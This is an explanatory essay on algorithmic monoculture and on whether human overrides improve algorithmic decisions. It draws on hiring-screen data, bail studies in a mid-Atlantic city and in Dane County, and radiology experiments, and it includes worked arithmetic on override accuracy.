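| Five people with independent errors | 30% | 0.24% |
| Five people who share one prejudice | 30% | 10% |
| One shared algorithm | 20% | 20% |
| One shared algorithm, with a lottery for those it rejects | 15% | 4.7% |
| Five algorithms with independent errors | 20% | 0.03% |

In the second row, all five employers reject the same 10% of good candidates, perhaps because of their accents, and make independent mistakes about the rest. This shared prejudice removes most of the protection. In the fourth row, each employer separately interviews a random quarter of the people the algorithm rejects. Five independent algorithms do better than any other arrangement in the table, including the independent humans.

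Researchers call reliance on a single algorithm a monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can destroy. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that one arbitrary rejection may not wrong anybody very much, but an algorithm that repeats it across a whole industry can shut a person out of work. Hedden and Raghavan note in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) that Creel and Hellman think this is a problem even if the people excluded share no race, sex or other social group.

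Monoculture can harm employers too. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person, with the second firm choosing from the remaining candidates. Each firm can use its own human evaluator or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

Two firms can make worse hires by sharing a ranking than by each using its own, even if all the rankings are equally accurate. In a small example with three candidates, any single ranking puts them in the right order 40% of the time. It swaps only the top two 20% of the time and only the bottom two 20% of the time. It drops the best candidate to last place 8% of the time, raises the worst to first place 8% of the time, and reverses the whole order 4% of the time. Two firms that share one such ranking hire the two best candidates 60% of the time, compared with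 63% if each has its own. The second firm benefits from a separate ranking because the top name on a new list is usually a better choice than the second name on a list that may already have led the first firm to a poor choice.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove, under fairly general conditions, that two firms sharing an algorithm can together hire worse people than if both had kept their human evaluators, even when the algorithm is somewhat more accurate than the humans. In these cases, each firm still does better by adopting the algorithm, whatever its rival does. The theorem shows that such algorithms exist, but it doesn't show that they are common. If the algorithm is accurate enough, sharing it is better for everyone.

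Raghavan has since become one of the more sceptical writers on the subject. Hedden and Raghavan point out that if 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be out of work whether or not the firms share an algorithm. The runner-up at one firm becomes the first choice of the next. They also doubt that human errors are independent, since interviewers tend to favour attractive people and mark down foreign accents. They suggest combining many algorithms into one that averages their scores. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, this combined algorithm produced the best hires, separate algorithms came a close second, and an ordinary shared algorithm was somewhat further behind. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models.

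The argument about a fixed number of jobs is a good reason to read the five-employer table as a count of rejections rather than unemployment, but it assumes that firms work down a ranking until every post is full. If they use a fixed pass mark, a rejected candidate doesn't move up when somebody else takes a job. Loans and disability benefits aren't fixed in number either, so a mistake that every lender repeats can reduce the number of people who get a loan.

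### Evidence from hiring

Fixed pass marks are common. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data on about 4 million applications to 156 employers that used pymetrics, a company whose algorithms score people on how they play online games. A score below 0.5 meant "do not recommend", and a human was then unlikely to look at the application. The algorithms rejected 42% of applications on average.

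Among people who applied for four jobs, the algorithms rejected 10% for all four. Among those who applied for ten, they rejected 4% for all ten. If the algorithms had rejected 42% of applicants for each job independently, the figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. That calculation is crude because some jobs were harder to get than others, but the real rates were also significantly higher than the study's own baseline, which allows for this. One reason is that pymetrics kept a person's game results for 330 days, so one distracted session could hurt an applicant's chances for most of a year.

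To see whether rejected people had chosen the wrong jobs, the team ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models. The least successful applicant passed 52. But people apply for only a handful of jobs. When the team simulated applications to jobs like those each person had sought, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

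Bommasani and colleagues compare these results with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms, which used a mixture of human and algorithmic screening. The pattern of rejections in that experiment was close to what independent decisions would produce. This is weaker evidence of variation between human judges than it seems, because the experimenters designed the applicants to be equally appealing, which left employers few differences in quality to agree about. Real applicants differ in quality, and the pymetrics data contain no measure of it. Some of the people whom every algorithm rejected may have been weak candidates whom five sensible people would also have rejected.

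Buying from different suppliers may not solve the problem if the suppliers all build on similar language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated firms that use such models to choose whom to interview. Somewhat more applicants got no interviews when the firms used models from one company, or all used the latest models, than when they picked models at random. The independent algorithms in the last row of the table may therefore be hard to find.

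### Choosing at random on purpose

An organisation that wants the benefits of variation can create it deliberately. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, start from the philosopher John Broome's view that people can have a claim to something even if there isn't enough for everyone. If one patient has a 51% chance of surviving with a new kidney and another has 49%, always choosing the first gives the second patient's claim no weight. A lottery that favours stronger claims gives both a chance.

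A lottery would be absurd if the chances were 99% and 1%, so the paper recommends one only for people near the cut-off. With 20 places and 100 applicants, for example, the top ten would get places outright and the next 20 would enter a weighted lottery for the other ten. In simulations with several decision-makers, these lotteries could reduce the share of people whom everyone rejected by more than 20%, while lowering the expected quality of the choices by about 2%. In Swiss unemployment data, where the aim was to help people who would otherwise stay out of work for a year, a similar lottery made the selection only 0.8% less accurate.

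Hedden and Raghavan are unconvinced by the appeal to fairness. They think fairness may simply require giving the job to the best candidate, and that Broome offers no real argument for giving a slightly weaker one a chance. But an employer rarely knows which candidate is slightly weaker. If a model scores two candidates 0.51 and 0.49, and retraining it on slightly different data would reverse their order, choosing the first is close to tossing a coin, except that every employer who uses the model gets the same result.

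Lotteries also let employers learn about candidates they would otherwise reject. Hedden and Raghavan consider the lack of such exploration perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. An employer whose algorithm always picks the candidates who look best never finds out how the others would have performed, much as a court that detains everyone above a cut-off never finds out which of them would have stayed out of trouble. Noisy human recruiters do some of this exploring by accident. With a lottery, the employer can measure the results because it knows which people got in by chance.

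Jain and colleagues reject human inconsistency as a substitute for a lottery. A tired recruiter doesn't give stronger candidates better odds, and prejudice can make her repeatedly misjudge the same groups. Human noise is worth keeping mainly when the realistic alternative is a single tool for a whole industry, people can apply to many employers, and the employers don't share prejudices. An industry that can use several independently built tools, or hold a lottery near the cut-off, can protect applicants equally well with fewer mistakes.

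None of this applies to prison sentences. Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice from their proposal because defendants aren't competing for anything scarce, so a shorter sentence for one doesn't require a longer sentence for another. A judge who departs from a sentencing rule therefore needs a reason that she can state openly and that other judges can adopt or an appeal court can reject, such as the injustice of the crack ratio.

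## Whether overrides correct the algorithm: the arithmetic and the bail studies

Meehl wanted to test overrides by recording how often people are right when they say that a case is different. For example, if judges override an algorithm because they predict that defendants won't come back to court, the test is to count how many of those overrides correct a mistake and how many create one.

### When an override helps

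Suppose an algorithm answers yes or no in every case, and a wrong yes is as bad as a wrong no. An override reverses the answer, which corrects a mistake if the algorithm was wrong and creates one if it was right. A reviewer's overrides therefore improve decisions overall only if the algorithm is wrong in more than half of the cases she overrides.

Overrides improve accuracy only if they correct more errors than they introduce, which is hard when the algorithm is usually right. Suppose it is right in 850 of 1,000 cases and the reviewer overrides 100. If she picks them at random, she will correct about 15 wrong answers but make about 85 right ones wrong, so the number of right answers falls to about 780. If 60 of her overrides are correct and 40 are wrong, the number rises to 870.

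She breaks even with 50 correct overrides, which means she overrides 50 of the algorithm's 150 wrong answers, or a third, and 50 of its 850 right answers, or about 6%. She therefore has to be about 5.7 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. This ratio is 850 divided by 150, so it rises quickly as the algorithm improves.

| Algorithm's accuracy | How many times as likely the reviewer must be to override a wrong answer as a right one |
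|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 |
| 70% | 2.3 |
| 85% | 5.7 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |

Reviewers who improve a mediocre algorithm may therefore make a better one worse, even if their own skill hasn't changed.

The reviewer can improve on the algorithm's decisions even if she is less accurate overall, provided she overrides it selectively. Suppose she is right 70% of the time when she judges cases alone, and her mistakes are unrelated to the algorithm's. She will disagree with it in about 360 of the 1,000 cases and be right in only 105 of those. If she overrides it every time they disagree, accuracy falls to her own 70%. If she overrides it only in the ten cases where she has seen something like a broken leg, and is right in nine, the number of correct decisions rises from 850 to 858, a small gain because such decisive facts are rare.

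The standard changes if one mistake is worse than the other. The invented county that jailed everyone with at least a 20% risk of serious crime was willing to detain four people needlessly to prevent one crime. Suppose it regards one serious crime as exactly as bad as four needless detentions. A judge who jails people the algorithm would release then has to be right more than one time in five. A judge who releases people the algorithm would detain has to be right more than four times in five, because one mistake cancels out four successes. In general, overrides that prevent a mistake *k* times as bad as the one they risk have to be right more than once in every *k* + 1 attempts.

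A judge can improve on this algorithm more easily by releasing people it would detain than by jailing people it would release, even though the releases have to be right four times in five and the jailings only one time in five. The algorithm has already sorted the defendants, so only 50 of the 700 people it would release in this county would commit a serious crime. For one in five of the people a judge jails from that group to be dangerous, the judge has to be about 3.3 times as likely to jail a dangerous person as a harmless one. Of the 300 people the algorithm would detain, 226 are harmless. The judge has to be only about 1.3 times as likely to release a harmless person as a dangerous one for four in five of those released to be harmless. This requirement is lower mainly because 200 of the 300 are right at the cut-off.

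A court that records only how many of its judges' overrides were correct would miss all of this. It needs separate figures for defendants judges jailed against the algorithm's advice and those they released against it.

### When a person and an algorithm do better together

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, ask when a person and an algorithm can together be more accurate than either alone. In the cases they consider, a clinician makes a diagnosis, sees the algorithm's, and then makes a final decision. Each of the three may be right or wrong.

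Their main result depends on two conditions. "Human Correction" is the override condition above: when the final decision sides with the clinician against the algorithm, the algorithm is wrong more than half the time. "Algorithmic Correction" holds if, when the clinician switches to the algorithm's answer, her first answer was wrong more than half the time.

Suppose the clinician never changes an answer that the algorithm agrees with. Her final decisions then differ from the algorithm's only when she overrides it, so they are more accurate than the algorithm's if and only if most of her overrides are correct. They are more accurate than her own first answers if and only if she is usually right to switch when she adopts the algorithm's answer. Her final decisions beat both only if both conditions hold, but if the algorithm is more accurate than she is to begin with, the first condition is enough,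 because decisions that beat the algorithm's must also beat her first answers.

Campagner and colleagues checked these conditions against seven datasets in which clinicians judged medical images, videos or heart traces. Five used a simulated algorithm, and two, on spinal X-rays and colorectal lesions, used a real one. The last column of the table comes from their counts of right and wrong answers and covers cases where clinicians disagreed with the algorithm and kept their own answer.

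| Task | Clinicians' first answers | Algorithm | Final decisions | Overrides in which the algorithm was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding risk in colonoscopy videos | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Knee MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
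| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |

Seeing the algorithm's answer improved the clinicians' accuracy in all seven tasks. In the first four, though, the algorithm alone would have done better still. In the other three, the clinicians were at least slightly more accurate than the algorithm to begin with, and most of their overrides were correct.

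Campagner and colleagues call the failure in the first four tasks a "dominance trap". They suggest that a strong algorithm can make people less likely to correct it, so that people and the algorithm together do no better than the algorithm alone.

Their counts don't fit that explanation very well. Across those four tasks, clinicians whose first answer was right kept it 86% of the time when the algorithm disagreed, compared with 69% in the three successful tasks. The clinicians in the supposed trap were therefore more willing to reject wrong advice, and their problem was that they also rejected correct advice more often. When their first answer was wrong and the algorithm was right, they kept the wrong answer 66% of the time, compared with 37% in the successful tasks.

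Some of the trap is also arithmetic. If an algorithm is more accurate than a clinician, it must be right in most of their disagreements. A clinician who always trusts herself will therefore fail the override condition, even if the algorithm hasn't affected her confidence. To find out whether strong algorithms discourage people from correcting them, researchers would have to give similar clinicians algorithms of different quality and compare the clinicians' responses.

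The assumption about agreement did not always hold in the X-ray task. Clinicians abandoned 16 correct answers that the algorithm had agreed with and corrected ten cases in which both had been wrong, for a net loss of six. Their overrides more than made up for this loss, with 45 correct and nine mistaken.

These conditions concern only accuracy, so they treat a missed fracture and a false alarm as equally bad. They also require knowing the right answer in every case. That is possible for X-rays with an established diagnosis, but not for defendants held in jail, because nobody can observe what they would have done if released.

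### What a court can't see

A court that jails a harmless defendant never finds out, because it sees only how released defendants behave. Researchers comparing judges with an algorithm face the same difficulty, known as the selection problem, because the judges' decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe.

Researchers can estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved by looking at released defendants with the same score, but this can mislead because the judge may have jailed some people after noticing something that the score leaves out. Suppose 100 defendants have the same score, and the judge releases 80, of whom eight commit a crime. If she jailed the other 20 at random, about two of them would also have committed a crime, so an algorithm that released all 100 would have led to about ten crimes. If she was good at spotting danger, perhaps ten of the 20 would have committed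 a crime, and the algorithm would have led to 18. The court's records would be the same in both cases, even though her decisions prevented about two crimes in the first and ten in the second.

A study that doesn't account for this will tend to overstate the algorithm's performance if judges have useful private information. If their private impressions are misleading, the people they jail may be safer than those they release, and the study will understate the algorithm's performance.

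Researchers get round the problem by using random assignment. If a rota assigns cases to judges more or less at random, a strict judge and a lenient one will see similar defendants, and the lenient judge's releases show how some of the people jailed by the strict judge would have behaved. A court can also run an experiment that randomly selects the cases in which a judge sees the algorithm's recommendation.

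### An algorithm against judges working without it

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known comparison of an algorithm with bail judges. The algorithm builds a long series of small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The paper simulates what would have happened if the algorithm, rather than the judges, had chosen whom to jail.

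Artificial Lawyer's *Legal AI Project Could Help Judges to Cut Crime* (2017) quotes the working paper's finding that the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.8% without jailing more people, or reduce the jail population by 42.0% without increasing crime. Gains this large would be worth having even if the simulation exaggerated them by half. But like the studies comparing clinicians with formulas, the simulation compares an algorithm with people working without it, so it can't show whether overrides help.

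A later study of New York City gives a more cautious estimate of how many judges predict badly. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic mistakes when they predict misconduct from defendants' characteristics. Because this is a minimum, the true share could be a minority or a majority of judges.

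*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews this literature and finds mixed results in comparisons of algorithms with human judges. It adds that the tools courts actually use are mostly much simpler than the one Kleinberg and colleagues built, and only moderately accurate. Reviews of these tools often measure accuracy as the chance that a tool rates someone who will offend or miss court as riskier than someone who won't. Guessing would score 0.5 on this measure and perfect prediction 1. In one systematic review of six pretrial tools, the scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, so a judge who can recognise the tools' mistakes would have many to correct.

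### Sixty-two judges who could override

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when overriding it, while the other 10% did better.

These figures come from a 2023 working paper by Angelova and colleagues, who studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The city had built a risk tool that scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on two risks, being arrested again and missing court. The tool recommended detention for anyone with the top score for a new arrest, about 16% of defendants. Judges could override it for any reason. They rejected 12% of its release recommendations and 54% of its detention recommendations, or 18% overall.

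A judge may override the tool because she thinks its prediction about a defendant is wrong, or because she is stricter or more lenient than its designers. To isolate skill at prediction, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of her defendants, they asked what the misconduct rate would have been if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. In this comparison, a judge who is more lenient than the tool's designers but ranks defendants as the tool does will have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm.

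Fixing the release rate also avoids having to decide how many needless detentions are as bad as one crime. A judge who jails someone the algorithm would release must then free someone it would jail. Her overrides help if the people she jails are more likely to cause trouble than the people she frees in their place.

Angelova and colleagues still had to solve the selection problem, since some of the people the algorithm would release were in jail. They did so in three steps.

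1. They took all the defendants at or below a given score. For each of the 62 judges, they calculated the share of these defendants whom the judge released and the share of those released who were arrested again or missed court.
2. They drew a line through the 62 points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. Because the court's rota gave the judges similar cases, the end of the line estimates how much misconduct there would be if a judge released everyone in the group.
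3. They repeated this for other scores, which gave the algorithm's misconduct rate at each judge's release rate, and then compared the two.

On average, defendants released by the judges had a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, higher than those the algorithm would have released. Angelova and colleagues estimate that following the algorithm at the judges' existing release rates would prevent about 300 cases of misconduct a year.

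They also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same share of defendants at random. This estimate is much less certain than the 90% figure, with a standard error of 14 percentage points, so the true share could be a little below half. Still, even the possibility that a lottery would do just as well makes a judge's discretion hard to defend.

The working paper also reports that releasing everyone would lower the misconduct rate from 15.9% under the judges to 14.7%. These are percentages of the people released, and the judges released only 83% of defendants. Of every 100 defendants, about 13 were released and then offended or missed court. If the court released everyone, that number would rise to nearly 15, and 17 more people would stay out of jail.

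All these results depend on extending the lines correctly. Without the random rota, Angelova and colleagues could have said only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm. But many judges released nearly all their low-scoring defendants, so the lines didn't have to extend far. When the team extended them only as far as the most lenient judge and considered the best and worst cases for everybody else, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

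The judges might also have had goals other than minimising missed hearings and new arrests. A judge who cares mainly about violence could look unskilled because she tolerates missed court dates. But the results were similar when the team counted only new violent offences, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. The more accurate judges also tended to be fairer, with smaller differences between the release rates of white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk, so the less accurate judges were not sacrificing accuracy for racial fairness.

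### What the better judges did differently

The better judges didn't override the algorithm less often, and they weren't more experienced. Gender, race, political affiliation and legal training made no significant difference either. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges, which was the only significant difference in background.

Both groups used the facts in the algorithm's data similarly. To see what else affected their decisions, Angelova and colleagues built models that predicted each group's decisions from those facts. As in Goldberg's study, the models left out the judges' departures from their usual habits. The less accurate judges did worse than the model of their own decisions, so their departures were mostly noise. The better judges outperformed their model, which suggests that they knew something useful that wasn't in the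 algorithm's data.

The less accurate judges paid more attention to some facts that predicted little. They were much less likely than the better judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state. They also set money bail about ten percentage points more often for defendants with the same risk score. The better judges more often required treatment for drug or alcohol problems, supervision, or no contact with a victim. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones gave more weight to defendants' mental health, addictions and finances, and less to their race.

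Judges' decisions also showed clear occasion noise after they heard a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, usually granted by a different judge. Over the next four shifts, the less accurate judges released 5.6 percentage points fewer of their other defendants, who had nothing to do with the offence. Their release rates were back to normal by the fourth shift. The more accurate judges hardly reacted. Across all judges, misconduct among released defendants didn't measurably fall after such an event, so the extra detentions seem to have had no benefit.

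These contrasts are less certain than the finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm. The "better" group included every judge whose estimated chance of underperforming the algorithm was below 90%, so some of them probably did underperform it. The estimates for individual judges are also imprecise, so a court that wanted to let only its best judges override would have trouble identifying them. Still, judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise, so the estimates don't just reflect luck.

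### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict all this. It analyses a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. In a random half of cases, the judge saw a recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The interim data covered 1,891 cases, and the main results concern whether people committed new crimes.

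The judge's decision differed from the PSA's recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases, and she agreed with it about six percentage points more often when she could see it. When the two differed, the recommendation was usually harsher.

Random assignment let researchers measure the effect of the recommendations without knowing how every defendant would have behaved, because the two halves of the trial contained about the same share of people who would commit no crime if released on a signature bond. If seeing the PSA led the judge to release more of those people, she must have demanded cash bail from correspondingly fewer. The recommendations made no significant difference to how often she demanded bail needlessly or released someone who went on to commit a crime.

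It was harder to tell how the PSA would have done on its own, because it never made a decision in the trial. When the PSA would have released someone on a signature bond but the judge demanded cash bail, nobody could know what that person would have done if released. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated the most and least favourable results the data allowed. Even in the most favourable case, the PSA would have imposed needless bail more often than the judge, and there was no clear difference in missed crimes. They also gave the same facts to Llama 3, an older open-source language model, and its decisions were also harsher than the judge's.

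The team concludes that replacing the judge with either algorithm makes classification worse, but their overall results for the PSA don't justify so strong a claim. If needless bail and a missed crime are equally bad, the data don't clearly favour the judge or the PSA. The judge is clearly better once needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed crime. For non-white defendants, she made fewer mistakes than the PSA even when both kinds counted equally. The PSA was not clearly better at any weighting the team tried, but the trial doesn't show which is better if a missed crime is four times as bad as needless bail.

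Ben-Michael and colleagues looked separately at cases where the PSA recommended bail and cases where it didn't, and found that the judge did not necessarily override its recommendations correctly. These interim results cover only about 40% of the trial's cases, and the paper presents them mainly to illustrate a new statistical method.

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies by Angelova and Ben-Michael and their colleagues tested different tools in different courts, and they also asked different questions.

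| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Built for the city and updated using its own cases | The PSA, combined with rules that turn its scores into a recommendation |
| Decision | Release or detention, with unpaid bail counted as detention | Signature bond or cash bail, whether or not the person pays |
| Outcome | A missed hearing or a new arrest | A new crime, in the main results |
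| How strict the algorithm is | As strict as the judge it is compared with | As strict as its own rules make it |
| Weighing the two kinds of mistake | Not needed, since the release rate is the same | Decides which of the two is better |
| Evidence | 37,855 cases, assigned to judges by a nearly random rota | 1,891 cases, with recommendations shown at random |

The algorithm's strictness may matter most. The same tool could do worse than a judge in the Wisconsin comparison and better in the other. In an invented example, 25 of 100 defendants would commit a new crime if released on a signature bond. The judge demands cash bail from 20 of the 100, and the tool recommends it for 40.

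| Who decides | People given cash bail | Needless bail | Missed crimes | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 20 | 12 | 17 | 29 |
| Tool, at its own cut-off | 40 | 24 | 9 | 33 |
| Same tool, at the judge's rate | 20 | 10 | 15 | 25 |

The tool is better than the judge at ranking people by risk, but its cut-off is too low, so it makes more mistakes overall and would lead to needless bail for twice as many people. If Dane County's PSA had the same fault, the county could fix it by raising the cut-off instead of having a judge override the tool case by case. The trial doesn't establish that the cut-off was the problem, though, and the PSA may also have been worse than the judge at ranking defendants.

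The mid-Atlantic study controls for strictness by having the algorithm release the same share of defendants as each judge did, about 70% for one judge and 95% for another. No court could copy this in practice, because it would preserve much of the noise the court wanted to remove. The court would have to choose one cut-off for everybody, and the results would then depend on how sensible that cut-off was, as they did in Dane County.

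The tools may also have differed in quality. The city had built its tool for its own population and updated it several times. The tool was nearly as accurate as the kind of algorithm that Kleinberg and colleagues used, and switching to that kind would have reduced misconduct by only another 0.4 percentage points. A tool developed elsewhere may fit local defendants less well, and Llama 3 had not been specially trained to predict who would reoffend in Wisconsin.

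Another difference is that all the judges in the mid-Atlantic city saw the tool's recommendations, while the Dane County judge worked without them in half of her cases. Albright found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that recommendations can change what judges do, and release rates in the city fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the advice changed from release to detention. The city's judges may have followed the algorithm in cases where they would have made a mistake alone. Their overrides measure how well they chose when to reject its advice, not how accurate they would have been without it.

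The city's judges also had little chance to learn anything beyond the algorithm's inputs. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which was held by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. The prosecutor was almost never there, and the public defender said little. The report did include some information that the algorithm lacked, such as signs of mental illness or a threat to a victim, and the better judges seem to have used it well. But a judge who doesn't question the defendant is unlikely to learn, for example, that the defendant missed his last hearing because he was in jail in another county.

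## Overrides in hiring, medicine, parole and child welfare

Most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than their algorithm when they overrode it, but they had little information beyond a written report and a few minutes of video. A manager who interviews a job applicant, a radiologist who reads a patient's notes or a parole officer who supervises someone for months can learn much more. If private information is what makes overrides useful, these people should do better than the judges.

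### Hiring managers and a job test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that recruit for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their technical skills, their personality and how they would handle situations at work. An algorithm rated each applicant green (most promising), yellow or red, based on which answers had predicted success among earlier workers. Managers saw the ratings but could hire a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one.

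The study measures the quality of a hire mainly by how long the person stayed. This is reasonable because the firms paid for weeks of training and then lost the typical worker after 99 days. The firms introduced the test in different places at different times, and workers hired with it stayed about 25% longer. The ratings therefore contained useful information, and managers must have used at least some of it.

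To measure overrides, Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception each time a manager hired one applicant over another with a better rating. Some applicant pools allow more exceptions than others, so they divided each count by the highest number possible. Suppose a manager must fill three posts from four green applicants, four yellow and two red. If she hires two greens and a yellow, she has chosen the yellow over the two remaining greens, which makes two exceptions. She would have made the most exceptions, 18, by hiring both reds and a yellow, so her exception rate is 2/18, or 11%.

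The average exception rate was 22%. For each standard deviation (roughly ten percentage points) that a manager's rate was above average, the people she hired stayed about 6% less time. Frequent exceptions also removed much of the test's benefit. The test lengthened workers' stays by about 26% in places with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% in places one standard deviation above the average.

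The results suggest that many exceptions came from prejudice or poor judgement. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made the most would have hired the best people.

The main weakness is that the data don't include job offers. A manager who hires a yellow applicant because every green one turned down the job looks the same in the data as a manager who passed over the greens. The results held in groups with at least as many greens as posts, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

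Some applicants whom managers had passed over were hired in a later month. Among them, greens and yellows who had lost out to a red applicant stayed 14% and 12% longer than the red. Greens who had lost out to a yellow stayed about 4% longer than the yellow, but that estimate is too imprecise to show a real difference. This comparison comes close to Meehl's test of whether a person is right when she says a case is different. But it leaves out applicants who were never hired, and they may have been weaker than those who eventually were.

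In the six firms that recorded output per hour, Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that managers' exceptions led to more productive hires. Faster work might have been a reason to accept a shorter stay.

The study compares managers who made many exceptions with managers who made few, so it doesn't show that a firm should forbid exceptions. A manager who overrides the test twice a year, because applicants have forged their references, could be right both times. The managers also had little chance to learn from their mistakes, since they generally didn't supervise the people they hired. The jobs were simple, with each worker performing a single task alone, and interviews may reveal more about someone who will have to lead a team.

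### Radiologists with a patient's history

Researchers cannot easily tell what a hiring manager learned in an interview. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, avoided this problem by controlling the private information themselves. They asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from 324 patients. In some cases the radiologists saw only the X-ray. In others they also saw an algorithm's estimates of how likely various conditions were, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the algorithm used.

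A patient's history can change what an X-ray means. A cloudy patch might be pus from an infection or blood from a tumour, and a tumour is more likely if the patient has no cough.

The team measured accuracy by how closely each assessment agreed with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists. By this standard, the algorithm was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, it scored 0.85, while a statistical combination of its estimates with the radiologists' assessments scored 0.88. The radiologists' assessments therefore contained information that the algorithm's estimates lacked, and somebody who combined the two well could have been more accurate than either.

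Access to patients' histories reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%, but access to the algorithm's estimates made no significant difference. Their assessments moved about 18% closer to the estimates when they could see them, so they weren't ignoring the algorithm. Seeing the estimates helped when the algorithm was confident that a condition was absent, but did harm when it was unsure.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how a radiologist revises her opinion:

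log(new odds) = *b* × log(strength of the algorithm's evidence) + *d* × log(her own odds)

The odds are the chance that the patient has the condition divided by the chance that he doesn't. The strength of the algorithm's evidence is how often its estimate occurs among patients with the condition divided by how often it occurs among patients without it. Ideally *b* and *d* would both be 1, and the radiologist would count only the evidence that the algorithm adds to what she already knows. In the best-fitting version of the model, *b* is 0.26 and *d* is 0.88, and radiologists treat the algorithm's evidence as if it were entirely new.

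Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20% chance of a condition (odds of 1 to 4). The algorithm then gives an estimate that is ten times as common among patients who have the condition as among those who don't. If this evidence were entirely new to her, the odds should rise to 10 to 4, or a 71% chance. With the weights from the model, she raises her estimate to only about 35%, so she underweights the algorithm's estimate.

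But the algorithm's estimate is based on the same X-ray. If the estimate reflects a cloudy patch that she had already taken into account, it gives her no new information, so she should stay at 20% and 35% is too high. The same habit can lead her to give the algorithm's evidence too little weight in one case and too much in another.

The second mistake matters because the radiologists' errors were correlated with the algorithm's. Both among patients with a condition and among those without it, radiologists working alone gave higher estimates where the algorithm did. An X-ray that misleads one is more likely to mislead the other, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

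Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a hospital should use the algorithm's estimate to decide who handles each case, and should usually leave the diagnosis to the algorithm alone or to a radiologist who can't see its advice. Training might change this conclusion, because many more cases would be worth giving to a radiologist with AI if radiologists combined its advice with their own judgement correctly.

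The weakest point of the experiment is its standard of accuracy, which relies on the judgement of five specialists. They can share a mistake, and many chest conditions have no definitive test that would reveal it. The specialists also saw the patients' histories, which the algorithm did not, and this put it at a disadvantage. The team got similar results with several other standards. The algorithm dates from 2019, and a newer one that could also read the histories would leave radiologists with less information that the algorithm lacks.

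Advice may also interfere with how people use what they know. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a working paper on radiologists in an experiment of the same kind, reports that without AI, the clinical history helped most in the cases where it was most informative. When the radiologists could also see the AI's predictions, this relationship reversed. Agarwal and colleagues found no significant change in the average value of the history, so the AI may have affected which patients benefited from the history more than how much they benefited overall. That would still be a serious problem, because a human reviewer is supposed to be most useful for patients whose histories are most informative.

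### Doctors using AI at work

Experiments with old X-rays can't show how radiologists behave after months of using a tool. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) tracked nearly 400 radiologists across more than 100,000 scans as their hospital system introduced software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the software's positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year.

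The radiologists may have learned when to trust the software, or they may have started checking it less carefully. Patients' death rates didn't change, but that is a crude measure of whether radiologists overrode the right findings. Each radiologist also ended up reading nearly twice as many scans per month, so the software may have helped the hospital system mainly by letting it handle more patients.

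The radiologists also differed, with some rejecting half of the positive findings and others accepting almost all of them. Unless they were reading very different kinds of scan, this is the sort of noise Kahneman expected overrides to bring back.

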